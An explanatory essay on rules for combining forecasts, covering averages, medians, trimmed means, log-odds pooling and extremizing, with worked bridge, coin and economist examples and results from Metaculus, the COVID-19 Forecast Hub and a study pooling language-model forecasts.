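Weighting climate models equally became harder to defend in the early 2020s, when several new models, nicknamed "hot models", projected more warming than other evidence supported. Suppose seven models project 3 °C of warming and three hot models project 5 °C. The simple average is 3.6 °C. If the three hot models are versions of one model, counting them as one lowers the average to 3.25 °C. Leaving them out lowers it to 3 °C.

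The family vote requires only knowledge of how the centres built their models, whereas excluding the hot models requires evidence that they are wrong. Weigel gives reasons for caution about using a model's fit to past warming as that evidence. Modellers have already used past observations to adjust their models, and processes that matter little today may matter much more in a warmer climate. Many studies have found only a weak relation between how well a model simulates the present and what it projects for the future.

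## How the mean, the median and other rules treat an extreme forecast

Once the members of a pool are chosen, their forecasts still have to be combined by some rule. The choice of rule hardly matters when the forecasts are close together. For example, the simple average of 20%, 30% and 40% is 30%, and the log-odds mean is 29.3%. But the rules can give very different results when one forecast is far from the rest.

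Suppose five engineers each estimate the chance that a bridge will have to close for emergency repairs this year. In one pool, the fifth estimate is much higher than the others, and in another it is much lower.

| Rule | 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 40% | Without the 40% | 10%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 0.01% | Without the 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 9.2% | 1.5% | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| Median | 2% | 1.5% | 10% | 11% |
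| Trimmed mean | 1.7% | 1.5% | 10.7% | 11% |
| Log-odds mean | 3.0% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 11.6% |

*(The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts. Figures rounded.)*

The log-odds mean is 3.0% for both pools, even though four of the five engineers in the second pool said 10% or more.

### How far one forecast can move the result

The simple average gives each of n forecasts a weight of 1/n. In the first pool, the fifth engineer can set the average anywhere from 1.2%, by forecasting 0%, to 21.2%, by forecasting 100%. But differences between very small probabilities barely affect the average. If the fifth engineer in the second pool forecast 0.001% instead of 0.1%, a hundredfold change, the average would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

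Whatever the fifth engineer forecasts, the median stays between 1% and 2% in the first pool and between 10% and 12% in the second. If the forecast falls outside that range, the median depends only on whether it is above or below the range, not on how far away it is. A fifth forecast of 3% would have had the same effect on the first pool's median as 40%.

The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of forecasts from each end and averages the rest. In the first pool, it stays between 1.3% and 1.7% whatever the fifth engineer forecasts, a narrower range than the median's. But removing the 40% also means removing a 1% that nobody had reason to doubt. A variant called Winsorizing keeps every member but replaces the extreme forecasts with the nearest remaining ones, which gives 1.6%. Trimming also fails if there are more outliers on one side than it removes. For forecasts of 1%, 1%, 2%, 40% and 40%,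 the trimmed mean is 14.3%, while the median is still 2%.

The log-odds mean takes the average, L, of the members' values of ln(p/(1 − p)) and converts it to the probability 1/(1 + e^−L). In a pool of five, dividing one member's odds by ten always lowers the pooled odds by 37%, however small that member's odds already were. A single forecast can therefore move the result without limit. This is what happens to the second pool as the fifth forecast shrinks:

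| Fifth forecast | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 9.6% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Log-odds mean | 7.3% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 1.9% |

A forecast of exactly 0% would make the log-odds mean 0%, and a pool that contains both 0% and 100% has no log-odds mean. Anyone using the rule therefore has to limit how extreme a forecast can be, and the choice of limit can affect the result as much as the forecasts do. If the fifth engineer says 0%, the pooled forecast is 7.3% when that 0% is raised to a floor of 1%, and 3.0% when the floor is 0.01%.

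### What each rule assumes about the outlier

One can compare the rules by the weight they effectively give the outlier. In the first pool, the other four engineers average 1.5%. A weight of 20% on the outlier and 80% on that average gives 9.2%, the same as the simple average. The equivalent weights for the other rules are:

| Rule | Weight on the 40% forecast | Weight on the 0.01% forecast |
|---|---|---|
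| Simple average | 20% | 20% |
| Median | 1% | 15% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.4% | 9% |
| Log-odds mean | 4% | 74% |

The log-odds mean protects well against the 40% forecast if it is a wild guess, but very poorly against a mistaken forecast of 0.01%. If the engineer who said 0.01% meant to type 10%, the mistake lowers the log-odds mean from about 11% to 3%. But if that engineer knows that a contractor replaced all the bearings last month, the simple average, the median and the trimmed mean all make too little use of that knowledge. The median and the trimmed mean also lose most of the information in the 40% forecast if the engineer who gave it has found a cracked bearing.

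Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, distinguish disagreement caused by random error from disagreement caused by different information. Averages, medians and trimmed means treat all disagreement as random error. In forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament team that identified the superforecasters, simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing random error.

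Even when all the disagreement is random, a simple average of probabilities tends to be too close to 50%. Suppose the evidence justifies 98%, or odds of 49 to 1. One forecaster overstates the odds fivefold and says 99.6%, and another understates them fivefold and says 90.7%. Their errors cancel in log odds, so the log-odds mean is 98%. The simple average is 95.2%, because a forecast near 100% has much more room to be too low than too high.

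The log-odds mean corrects this distortion, but it is no better than the other rules at combining separate pieces of evidence. Satopää points out in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that means and medians always lie between the lowest and highest forecast, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. For example, a jack, a queen and a king are dealt to three players, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each gives the third player a 50% chance. Neither of them can have the king, since its holder would have said 0%. The third player is therefore certain to win, but every rule in the table gives 50%.

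### The case for the log-odds mean

Some forecasters recommend the log-odds mean as the default for probabilities, partly because it gives the same result whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two engineers give a bridge a 10% and a 50% chance of closing. An inspection then finds rust, which is three times as likely in bridges that will close as in those that won't. Each engineer should triple their odds, which raises the forecasts to 25% and 75%. The log-odds mean of those is 50%. Pooling the original forecasts first gives 25%, and tripling those odds also gives 50%.

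Pooling first gives the same answer. The log-odds mean of 10% and 50% is 25%, and tripling the odds turns that into 50%. With the simple average, the order matters. Updating first gives 50%, but pooling first gives 30%, which becomes 56% after updating on the rust. Statisticians call the log-odds mean *externally Bayesian* because it gives the same answer in either order, so the group behaves like one person who updates correctly.

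This attractive property applies to evidence that everyone sees. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg examine what happens when people gather evidence separately. Two people start with the same beliefs about a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in 100 different tosses. Each then states how likely every possible bias of the coin is. Pooling these beliefs geometrically, which extends the log-odds mean to more than two possibilities, gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Someone who saw all the tosses would have counted 100 heads in 200. The geometric pool therefore reflects the right proportion of heads but is as uncertain as if half the data were missing. The simple average does worse, with one peak near a 30% chance of heads and another near 70%, although the combined evidence favours 50%.

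Yet the simple average can be the better rule when the same people forecast only the next toss. Suppose they start out treating every bias as equally likely, and one sees 90 heads in 100 tosses while the other sees 50. Their forecasts are 89.2% and 50%. Someone who had seen all 200 tosses would forecast 69.8%. The simple average is 69.6%, and the log-odds mean is 74.2%. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the simple average comes this close to the forecast from all the tosses whenever the two samples are large, separate and equal in size.

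The other argument for the log-odds mean is that an expert who says 0.01% rather than 0.1% presumably has a good reason, and the pooled forecast should reflect it. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that the more extreme probability doesn't always rest on more evidence. Suppose one expert gives every sequence of 20 coin tosses the same chance, about one in a million, and another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert is claiming to know something unusual about the coin, even though 10% is less extreme than one in a million.

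### The case for averaging probabilities

The simple average of several models' probabilities gives the exact chance of an event when one of the models is correct, the others add no information, and each is equally likely to be the correct one.

In a standard example, two surveyors estimate the chance that a holiday flat will collapse on any given night. One says 50%, and the other says 0.00000000001%. The simple average is 25%, which would make the flat too dangerous to sleep in. The log-odds mean is about one in 3 million, which makes the flat look safe.

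Defenders of the log-odds mean answer that neither estimate is believable. A building with a 50% chance of collapsing each night has less than a 1% chance of lasting a week, and the chance that a surveyor has made a mistake is far higher than one in ten trillion. That objection to the example is fair, but the argument also works with ordinary numbers. Suppose an investor can take $10 now or receive $500 if a project succeeds. One expert gives the project a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If the experts are equally likely to be right, the gamble is equally likely to be worth $50 or $0.50, which averages $25.25. The simple average of the probabilities, 5.05%, gives the same value. The log-odds mean is 1.04%, which values the gamble at only $5.22, so an investor who used it would wrongly take the $10.

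Even with rival models, averaging the probabilities first can give the wrong answer. If an institution has either a 10% or a 0.1% chance of failing each year, its expected lifetime is either 10 or 1,000 years, for an average of 505. The average probability of 5.05% gives about 20 years, and the log-odds mean gives about 96. Both are far too low, because each year the institution survives is evidence for the smaller risk. Similarly, if the flat is still standing after one night, its chance of collapsing on the next falls from 25% to about 17%. Calculating the quantity of interest under each model and then averaging the results is safer.

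*Average probabilities, not log odds* also objects that the log-odds mean can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose three firms bid for a contract that one of them will win. Each of three experts gives a different firm 50% and the other two 25% each. The log-odds mean gives every firm 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. Dividing each probability by the total fixes this, but then a firm's probability depends on whether anyone asked about its rivals. The simple average gives each firm one third without any adjustment.

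The two sides have different pools in mind. The simple average suits rival models that don't account for the chance that they are wrong, while the log-odds mean suits careful people who have already allowed for that chance and for one another's arguments. Many pools fit neither description well, and the forecasts alone may not show which is closer. Suppose nine people give an event a chance of one in 100 million and a tenth gives it 10%. The simple average is 1%, and the log-odds mean is about one in 20 million. If the event is winning a lottery, the tenth person is badly wrong and the simple average is far too high. But a reader's comment on the same post describes a case where the tenth person is right. The question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. The nine judged by the length of the sequence, while the tenth looked it up and found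 it in the virus that causes COVID-19.

### What the score comparisons show

Metaculus users' forecasts provide one large test, covering 847 resolved yes-or-no questions.

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds mean | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Simple average | 0.138 | 0.122 |

*(Brier scores.)*

The log-odds mean did best under both weightings, but giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule. In a later version of the test, the gap was narrower on the most recent 330 questions, where the log-odds mean scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the simple average 0.094.

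This is weak evidence about outliers. The test used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so nobody could enter 0.01%, and half the questions had at least 78 forecasters, so each had little influence. Much of the advantage probably came from correcting underconfidence. Metaculus users as a group were underconfident in earlier years, and when all the forecasts are on the same side of 50%, the log-odds mean is at least as far from 50% as the simple average. As the users became better calibrated, there was less underconfidence to correct.

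A simulation in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests another reason the log-odds mean can beat the simple average. The experts followed the same stream of news, but each stopped at a random time and gave a calibrated forecast. Those who had seen more news tended to give more extreme forecasts. The log-odds mean gives extreme forecasts more weight than the simple average does, so it tended to favour the better-informed experts. It beat the simple average, and by more when the news moved the probability more sharply.

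The ranking was reversed for a pool of AI models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 language models and scored them on 94 questions whose outcomes came after the models' training data ended. The simple average beat the median, with a Brier score of 0.313 against 0.343, and the log-odds mean did worse than both. The order was the same for two smaller pools.

| Rule | Ten models run by AI companies | Five smaller models run locally |
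|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.312 | 0.340 |
| Median | 0.343 | 0.354 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.360 | 0.378 |

All these scores are worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would earn. The simple average probably scored better than the median because it stayed closer to 50%. Douven suggests instead that it captured more of the models' information, but the average of all 15 gave true statements a higher probability than false ones only about half the time, as expected from guessing. When forecasts contain no information and about half the statements are true, the expected Brier score is 0.25 plus the average squared distance from 50%. A score of 0.313 then corresponds to a typical distance of 25 percentage points, and 0.343 to about 30.

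The Metaculus and AI results are therefore compatible. Moving the pooled forecast away from 50% helps when forecasters are underconfident, and moving it towards 50% helps when they are overconfident. Neither comparison shows which rule is best for a small pool with one strange forecast.

### Trimming probability distributions

Forecasters of inflation or growth often give a probability distribution instead of a single number. These distributions are usually pooled by averaging the probabilities they give each outcome, a method statisticians call a *linear opinion pool*. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, point out that this kind of pool tends to become underconfident as its members disagree more.

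The pool's variance equals the average of the members' own variances plus the variance of their central forecasts. Suppose five economists expect inflation of 1%, 1.8%, 2%, 2.2% and 3%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The pool's standard deviation is 0.82 percentage points. If each economist is right about their own uncertainty, the pool's distribution is probably too wide.

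Jose and colleagues propose *exterior trimming*, which removes the distributions with the lowest and highest means before averaging. (Another version trims the lowest and highest probabilities separately at each possible value of inflation.) Removing the economists at 1% and 3% reduces the standard deviation to 0.53.

If the members are overconfident and close together, the pool may still be too narrow. For this case, Jose and colleagues recommend *interior trimming*, which removes the moderate forecasts and keeps the extreme ones. Dropping the middle three economists in the example would raise the standard deviation to 1.12. They found that trimmed pools can outperform the linear opinion pool on data from the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters.

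This kind of trimming adjusts the pool's confidence, whether or not the removed forecasts are bad. Always dropping the outer forecasts, on the theory that outliers are mistakes, will make an overconfident pool even more overconfident. The pool's past calibration is a better guide to whether its confidence should be raised or lowered.

Averaging *quantiles* also avoids the extra width. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a given chance of falling below. If an economist sees a 95% chance that inflation will be below 3%, their 95% quantile is 3%. If the five economists' distributions are all bell curves, averaging their quantiles gives another bell curve, centred on 2%. Its standard deviation is 0.5 however much the economists disagree. Darden School of Business' *Too many expert opinions in the bunch?* describes research that found this method a workable and sometimes better alternative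 to averaging probabilities.

### Why the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub moved to the median

In April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began publishing an equally weighted average of the quantiles in participating teams' forecasts of deaths. Ray, Wattanachit and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Forecasts of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the U.S*, found that the average's 95% ranges contained 92% to 96% of outcomes through late July, once the ranges were rounded outwards to whole numbers of deaths.

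The Hub nevertheless switched to the median of each quantile in July 2020. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) explains that teams occasionally submitted forecasts far from the rest because of software errors, incorrect assumptions or irregular data. Unlike a probability, a forecast of deaths has no fixed upper limit, so one mistake can move the average by any amount. If five teams put the upper end of their range at 300, 320, 350, 400 and 20,000 deaths, the average is 4,274 and the median is 350.

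*Comparing ensemble approaches for short-term probabilistic COVID-19 forecasts in the U.S.* (Brooks, Ray and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from California in June 2020, when a few models with very high upper quantiles pulled up the average much more than the median. Another example came after the switch, in February 2021, when Ohio's data contained a large spike in deaths that a later revision spread over earlier weeks. Some forecasts made before the revision differed by several orders of magnitude.

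The mean and the median scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly, generally when a team had submitted an extreme forecast. The median usually did better both on average and in its worst weeks, often by a large margin. The European COVID-19 hub also changed from the mean to the median in July 2021, according to *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*.

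However, the median tended to produce lower forecasts than the average did, and the Hub's forecasts of cases were already too low, so the median made their calibration worse. The median can also ignore a model that is right when the others are wrong. Ray and colleagues report that only one model predicted the rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave in July 2021. A few weeks later, as the wave began to recede, the same model predicted further growth and had the worst score of all, so a rule that relied on it in July would have had to drop it by the peak.

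### Choosing a rule

| Situation | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities are moderate and close together | Simple average | Very little, since the rules nearly agree |
| Careful, calibrated forecasters give probabilities near 0% or 100% | Log-odds mean, with a limit on extreme forecasts | One mistaken forecast near 0% or 100% can dominate |
| Exactly one of several models is right | Average the results calculated under each model, weighted by its chance of being right | A model that nobody should take seriously still counts |
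| Typing or software errors are likely, and there is no time to check | Median, or a trimmed mean if errors are rare | The rule discards most of what an informed outlier knows |
| Forecasts have no upper limit, as with deaths or costs | Median of each quantile | The result may be too low at the start of a surge |
| Members are overconfident | Simple average | The pool may still be overconfident |
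| Disagreement makes a pool of distributions too wide | Exterior trimming, or averaging quantiles | The pool becomes too narrow if members are overconfident |
| The outlier may know something the others don't | Ask for the reasons before applying any rule | A persuasive explanation may still be wrong |

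## Telling an informed outlier from a wild guess

Ten people forecast whether a bridge will close for emergency repairs this year. Nine of them know only that one in ten such bridges closes, so they say 10%. The tenth has also seen an inspection result that is 81 times as likely for a bridge that will close as for one that won't. This raises the odds of closure from 1:9 to 81:9, so the tenth says 90%.

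Suppose nine forecasters say 10% and a tenth says 90%. The simple average is 18%, the log-odds mean is 15% and the median is 10%. If the tenth has evidence the others lack that justifies 90%, anyone who knew everything the ten know would also say 90%. If the tenth is only guessing, the right answer is 10%. The ten forecasts are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the forecasts gives the same answer in both.

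The person running the pool usually can't be sure which case holds. Suppose that, given the report of 90%, there is a 30% chance that the tenth forecaster is informed. The right answer is then 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%. The simple average would be right if that chance were 10%, the log-odds mean if it were about 6%, and the median if it were zero.

Forecasting 34% instead of the simple average lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.224. Finding out whether the tenth forecaster is informed lowers it further, to 0.09. A phone call to that forecaster could therefore reduce the expected score by about five times as much as a better formula does.

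A long archive of past forecasts can help tell an informed outlier from a wild guess. If one forecaster said about 90% while the crowd said 10% on 50 past questions, and the event happened on 17 of them, then 34% is a reasonable forecast for the next such question. Few pools have that many similar cases, so it usually makes sense to consider the forecaster as well.

### The record on earlier departures from the crowd

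An informed forecaster who says 90% is right nine times in ten, while a guesser who says 90% about events with a 10% base rate is right one time in ten. Each earlier hit on such an event therefore multiplies by nine the odds that the forecaster is informed, and each miss divides them by nine. If the chance that the forecaster is informed starts at 30%, one earlier hit raises that chance to 79% and makes the best forecast for the current event 74%. One earlier miss instead lowers the chance to 5% and makes the best forecast 14%. Real people are sometimes informed and sometimes guessing, so their records should move the estimate less than this.

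A forecaster's misses matter as much as the hits, but people tend to forget them. Suppose two forecasters answer 200 questions, and the event happens on 20 of them. The careful forecaster says 90% on ten questions and 6% on the rest. The reckless one says 90% on 100 questions picked at random and 10% on the rest.

| | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 90% | 10 | 100 |
| Times the event then happened | 9 | 10 |
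| Brier score on all 200 questions | 0.056 | 0.41 |

Anyone who counts only the unlikely events that each forecaster called correctly will prefer the reckless one.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found this pattern in a model, in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell says that the analyst who correctly called the most unusual events, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, and credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

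Fang argues in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts. Some of those forecasts come true, and the rest are large errors.

Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. They found a correlation of 0.53 between how often a person made such forecasts when the outcome was extreme too and the person's average error. The market blog Daily Speculations objects that some correlation would arise naturally from the way Denrell and Fang constructed the measure, and that the survey data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The first objection is probably right, since someone who is often far from the consensus will have both hits and large misses, but that is also the reason not to judge forecasters by their hits. The short period is a more serious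 problem. Economists face the same few surprises in any three years, so the size of the correlation could be quite different in another period.

Denrell goes further in the interview and says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. That is too strong as a general rule. The careful forecaster in the table made only ten bold predictions, and nine came true. Judging a forecaster requires knowing the share of their departures from the crowd that turned out well, which nobody can work out from a list of famous successes. Starting with disasters that happened and looking for who predicted them has the same fault, because someone who always predicts disaster may well come out on top.

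### Reasons, sources and the reaction of the others

If the tenth forecaster has no track record, one can ask what the 90% is based on. Another person can check a reason like "The inspector found a cracked bearing on 3 March", but not "I have a bad feeling about that bridge." It also helps to ask whether the other nine knew about the inspection. If they had all read the report and still said 10%, the tenth has no extra information and is interpreting the same report differently.

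A fluent explanation isn't much evidence on its own that an outlier is informed. Forecasters who express more uncertainty in their written reasons tend to be more accurate, so an explanation that includes no doubts deserves no extra credit.

The next step is to show the reasons to the other nine and ask each of them privately for a new forecast. If they all move to 90%, every pooling rule gives 90%. If they stay at 10%, they may have found a flaw, or they may be stubborn. Suppose the nine would all stay put 20% of the time if the evidence were good and 90% if it were worthless. Their staying put then lowers the chance that the tenth is informed from 30% to 9%, and the right forecast to 17%.

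Satopää and colleagues, who studied pooling rules using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, argue that when forecasters can talk to one another, the disagreement that remains is probably almost all noise. An outlier who has worked alone may therefore deserve more attention than one who has already argued the case to a team and convinced no one. But teams can also be wrong together, especially if one confident member speaks first. Collecting forecasts before and after discussion at least shows who changed their mind.

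### Incentives to stand out

Some forecasters have reason to report a number they don't believe. Suppose ten people all think an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the best score on that question wins a prize. If all ten say 60%, they tie, and each can expect a tenth of the prize. If one says 61% instead, that person wins the whole prize whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Saying 59% would win it 40% of the time.

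According to a summary of research by CXO Advisory, which reviews investment research, forecasters in this kind of contest exaggerate to try to beat one another. This makes them look overconfident even if they aren't, so the reader should move their probabilities back towards 50%.

Denrell says he and Fang chose the Wall Street Journal survey because its members had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. These forecasters may still have had an incentive to be noticed. Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* studied the same panel and found results consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those who work for financial institutions. An independent consultant probably gains more from publicity than a bank's economist. Houck's *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel* reports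 a 2002 finding by Lamont that forecasters often move further from the consensus as they become older and more established. This could mean they seek attention, or that they no longer fear looking foolish.

So some of the bold forecasters in Denrell and Fang's data may have been good judges who exaggerated on purpose. Their motive makes little difference to someone running a pool, since the exaggerated number still goes into the average. But such forecasters might give a better forecast if asked privately, with no publicity at stake.

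### Extremizing when the evidence is scattered

All these checks require an outlier. Often there isn't one, because many people who roughly agree each hold a little of the useful information.

Suppose two people start from 50% and each moves to 80% after seeing an independent piece of evidence. Multiplying their odds, as in the first section, gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If they both saw the same piece of evidence, the right answer is 80%. The simple average, the median and the log-odds mean all give 80% in both cases.

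One way to extremize is to multiply the distance between the pool's log odds and the base rate's log odds by a factor, d:

**new log odds = base rate's log odds + d × (pool's log odds − base rate's log odds)**

A factor of 1 leaves the forecast alone. The right factor for the two people depends on how much of their evidence they share, measured in log odds:

| Evidence in common | Right answer | Factor |
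|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 2 |
| Half | 89% | 1.5 |
| All | 80% | 1 |

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, build a general model in which forecasters are calibrated and disagree only because they use different parts of the available information. They show how the best amount of extremizing changes with the overlap in forecasters' information. They contrast this with the older view that each forecast is a true probability plus a random error. To hold that view, one has to assume that everyone applies the same procedure to the same data and makes many small mistakes.

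The size of the group matters too. If ten people each reach 80% and share 90% of their evidence, their ten private tenths add up to as much as one person's whole evidence, so the right factor is 1.9 and the answer is 93%. If they shared only half their evidence, the factor would be 5.5 and the answer 99.95%. Misjudging the overlap can therefore make a forecast far too confident.

According to a class on forecasting published by Edge (2015), US officials put the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from about 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%. If the officials had all read the same files, they differed mostly in how they interpreted them, and an estimate near 75% was reasonable. If they held separate evidence, the right estimate could have been much higher. For example, if two people start at 50% and each reach 75% from independent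 evidence, their combined estimate should be 90%. The president couldn't tell from the spread of the estimates which situation he was in.

Extremizing also needs the right starting point. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, consider a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence for rain, so the forecast should go up, but extremizing away from 50% pushes it down. If the average comes from two people with independent evidence, the right answer is 42%, while doubling the log odds gives 16%.

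The same mistake would do harm in the bridge example. Extremizing the log-odds mean of 15% by a factor of 1.73 raises it to 19% when done away from the 10% base rate, but lowers it to 5% when done away from 50%. A factor of 10 away from the base rate would recover the tenth forecaster's 90%, but it would also give 90% if that forecaster were guessing.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

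Ranjan and Gneiting, in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average is never calibrated if it gives weight to at least two different calibrated forecasts. To see how this happens, suppose the two people with independent evidence are both calibrated and each says either 80% or 20%.

| Forecasts | How often | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
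| One of each | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

Each person's Brier score is 0.16. Averaging their forecasts improves the score to 0.131, and replacing 80% with 94% and 20% with 6% would improve it further, to 0.118.

Satopää and Ungar explain the result through how much forecasts vary from one question to the next. A calibrated forecaster with no information says 50% every time, and one with more information moves further from 50%. A forecast that used everything the two people know would have to vary at least as much as either of theirs. In the example, each person's forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Averaging them lowers it to 25, while combining them ideally would raise it to 36. Satopää and Ungar show that the same thing happens with forecasts of quantities such as economic growth, and they point out that medians also reduce variation.

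If the true chances were 20%, 50% and 80% whenever the average took those values, its expected Brier score would be 0.189. Its actual score is 0.131, so the average is better than its own probabilities imply. The difference, 0.058, is twice the expected spread between the two forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves this relationship for a wide class of scores and for full probability distributions. It also finds that averaging quantiles leaves some underconfidence, though less than averaging probabilities does.

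All of this assumes that the pool's members are calibrated. If they are overconfident, extremizing can undo the benefit of averaging. Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to fit a curve to past forecasts and outcomes, which can make the average more or less extreme.

### How far to extremize

Nobody running a pool knows exactly how much the members' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, therefore look for a pooling rule that does reasonably well in the worst case. They imagine an opponent who sees the rule and then chooses what each expert knows to make it perform badly. The opponent's only constraint is roughly that each further piece of evidence must add less than the one before.

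They score a rule by how much it improves on always forecasting the base rate, as a share of the improvement that someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve. These are the shares they can guarantee:

| Experts | One picked at random | Simple average | Extremized average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

The factor behind the last column approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. It moves the average away from the base rate, so using it requires knowing the base rate. In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman stresses that this guarantee is substantially better than any rule could offer without knowing the base rate.

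A simpler case shows why the factor is moderate. Suppose k experts have either completely shared or completely independent evidence, and nobody knows which. The right factor is 1 if the evidence is shared and k if it is independent. The best compromise is 2k/(k + 1), which is always below 2. For ten experts it is 1.8 and achieves only a third of the possible improvement. The worst-case factor is therefore a cautious choice for someone who knows very little about the experts, and someone who knows more should be able to do better.

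The condition of diminishing returns can also fail. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Answering it requires knowing both tosses, and one alone is no help. Each person, seeing only their own coin, says 50%, so no factor helps.

Neyman and Roughgarden wrote about estimates of quantities under squared error, so using their factor on log odds is a step beyond what they proved. It nevertheless did well on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, when recent forecasts had more weight:

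| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Log-odds mean | 0.116 |
| Extremized away from 50%, with the worst-case factor | 0.111 |
| Extremized away from 50%, with the factor that fitted best (1.55) | 0.111 |
| Extremized away from 36%, with the worst-case factor | 0.106 |

The 36% in the last row is the share of these questions that ended in a yes, which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Nobody knew the best-fitting factor then either. Unless a pool is perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve its past scores, but that is weak evidence that the same factor will improve the next forecast. By Metaculus's own measure, for instance, its users' underconfidence fell from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterwards, so a factor fitted to the early years would have been too large for the later ones.

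A fairer test fits the extremizing factor to the latest 100 questions and applies it to the ones that follow. Over about 200 Metaculus questions, this performed almost the same as the plain log-odds mean or the median. The gain may be small because Metaculus users can see the community prediction and read one another's comments, so they already share much of their evidence. Extremizing helps more when people forecast without seeing one another's answers.

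### How much disagreement is noise

Extremizing treats people's forecasts as honest summaries of different evidence. Satopää and colleagues use the *bias, information and noise model* to estimate how far that is true. In the model, an event happens if the total effect of a large collection of signals is positive. A forecaster picks up some of these relevant signals, which are information, and some irrelevant ones, which are noise. Bias is a consistent tilt towards yes or no. With forecasts and outcomes for many questions, they can estimate all three and then work out how much of a pooling rule's gain comes from each.

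Satopää and colleagues applied it to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts of political events. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before the outcome, simple averaging lowered the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise. But it did not combine what different people knew. It increased bias and reduced information, which together raised the score by 0.02, leaving a net improvement of 0.05.

They also tested a method that tries to do both. It estimates the noise from how much the forecasts disagree, since very large disagreement is only possible when there is noise. It then usually moves the pooled forecast away from a starting probability. Only about half of its gain came from reducing noise. It was the most accurate of the statistical rules overall, and with five forecasts it already matched the best kind of averaging.

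The method did worse than a plain average of transformed probabilities, though, in crowds made up almost entirely of teammates. It always assumes that some of the disagreement reflects separate information. People who have already shared what they know may have hardly any separate information left, so the method extremizes noise.

The time left before the outcome also matters. Far ahead of an event, forecasters have little information that others lack, and the method gained more from correcting bias. As the event approaches, those who follow the news closely learn things that others miss. An outlying forecast made in the last week is therefore more likely to be informed than one made six months ahead, at least if the other forecasters have stopped updating.

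### Surprisingly popular answers

Another way to recover what a minority knows is to ask people to predict the others' answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city, and they have no reason to expect much disagreement. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to get it wrong. The crowd therefore overestimates how many will say yes, and "no" is selected because more people give that answer than the crowd predicted.

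Prelec and colleagues compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. They construct a model in which the two questions produce identical votes and identical confidence:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
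| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

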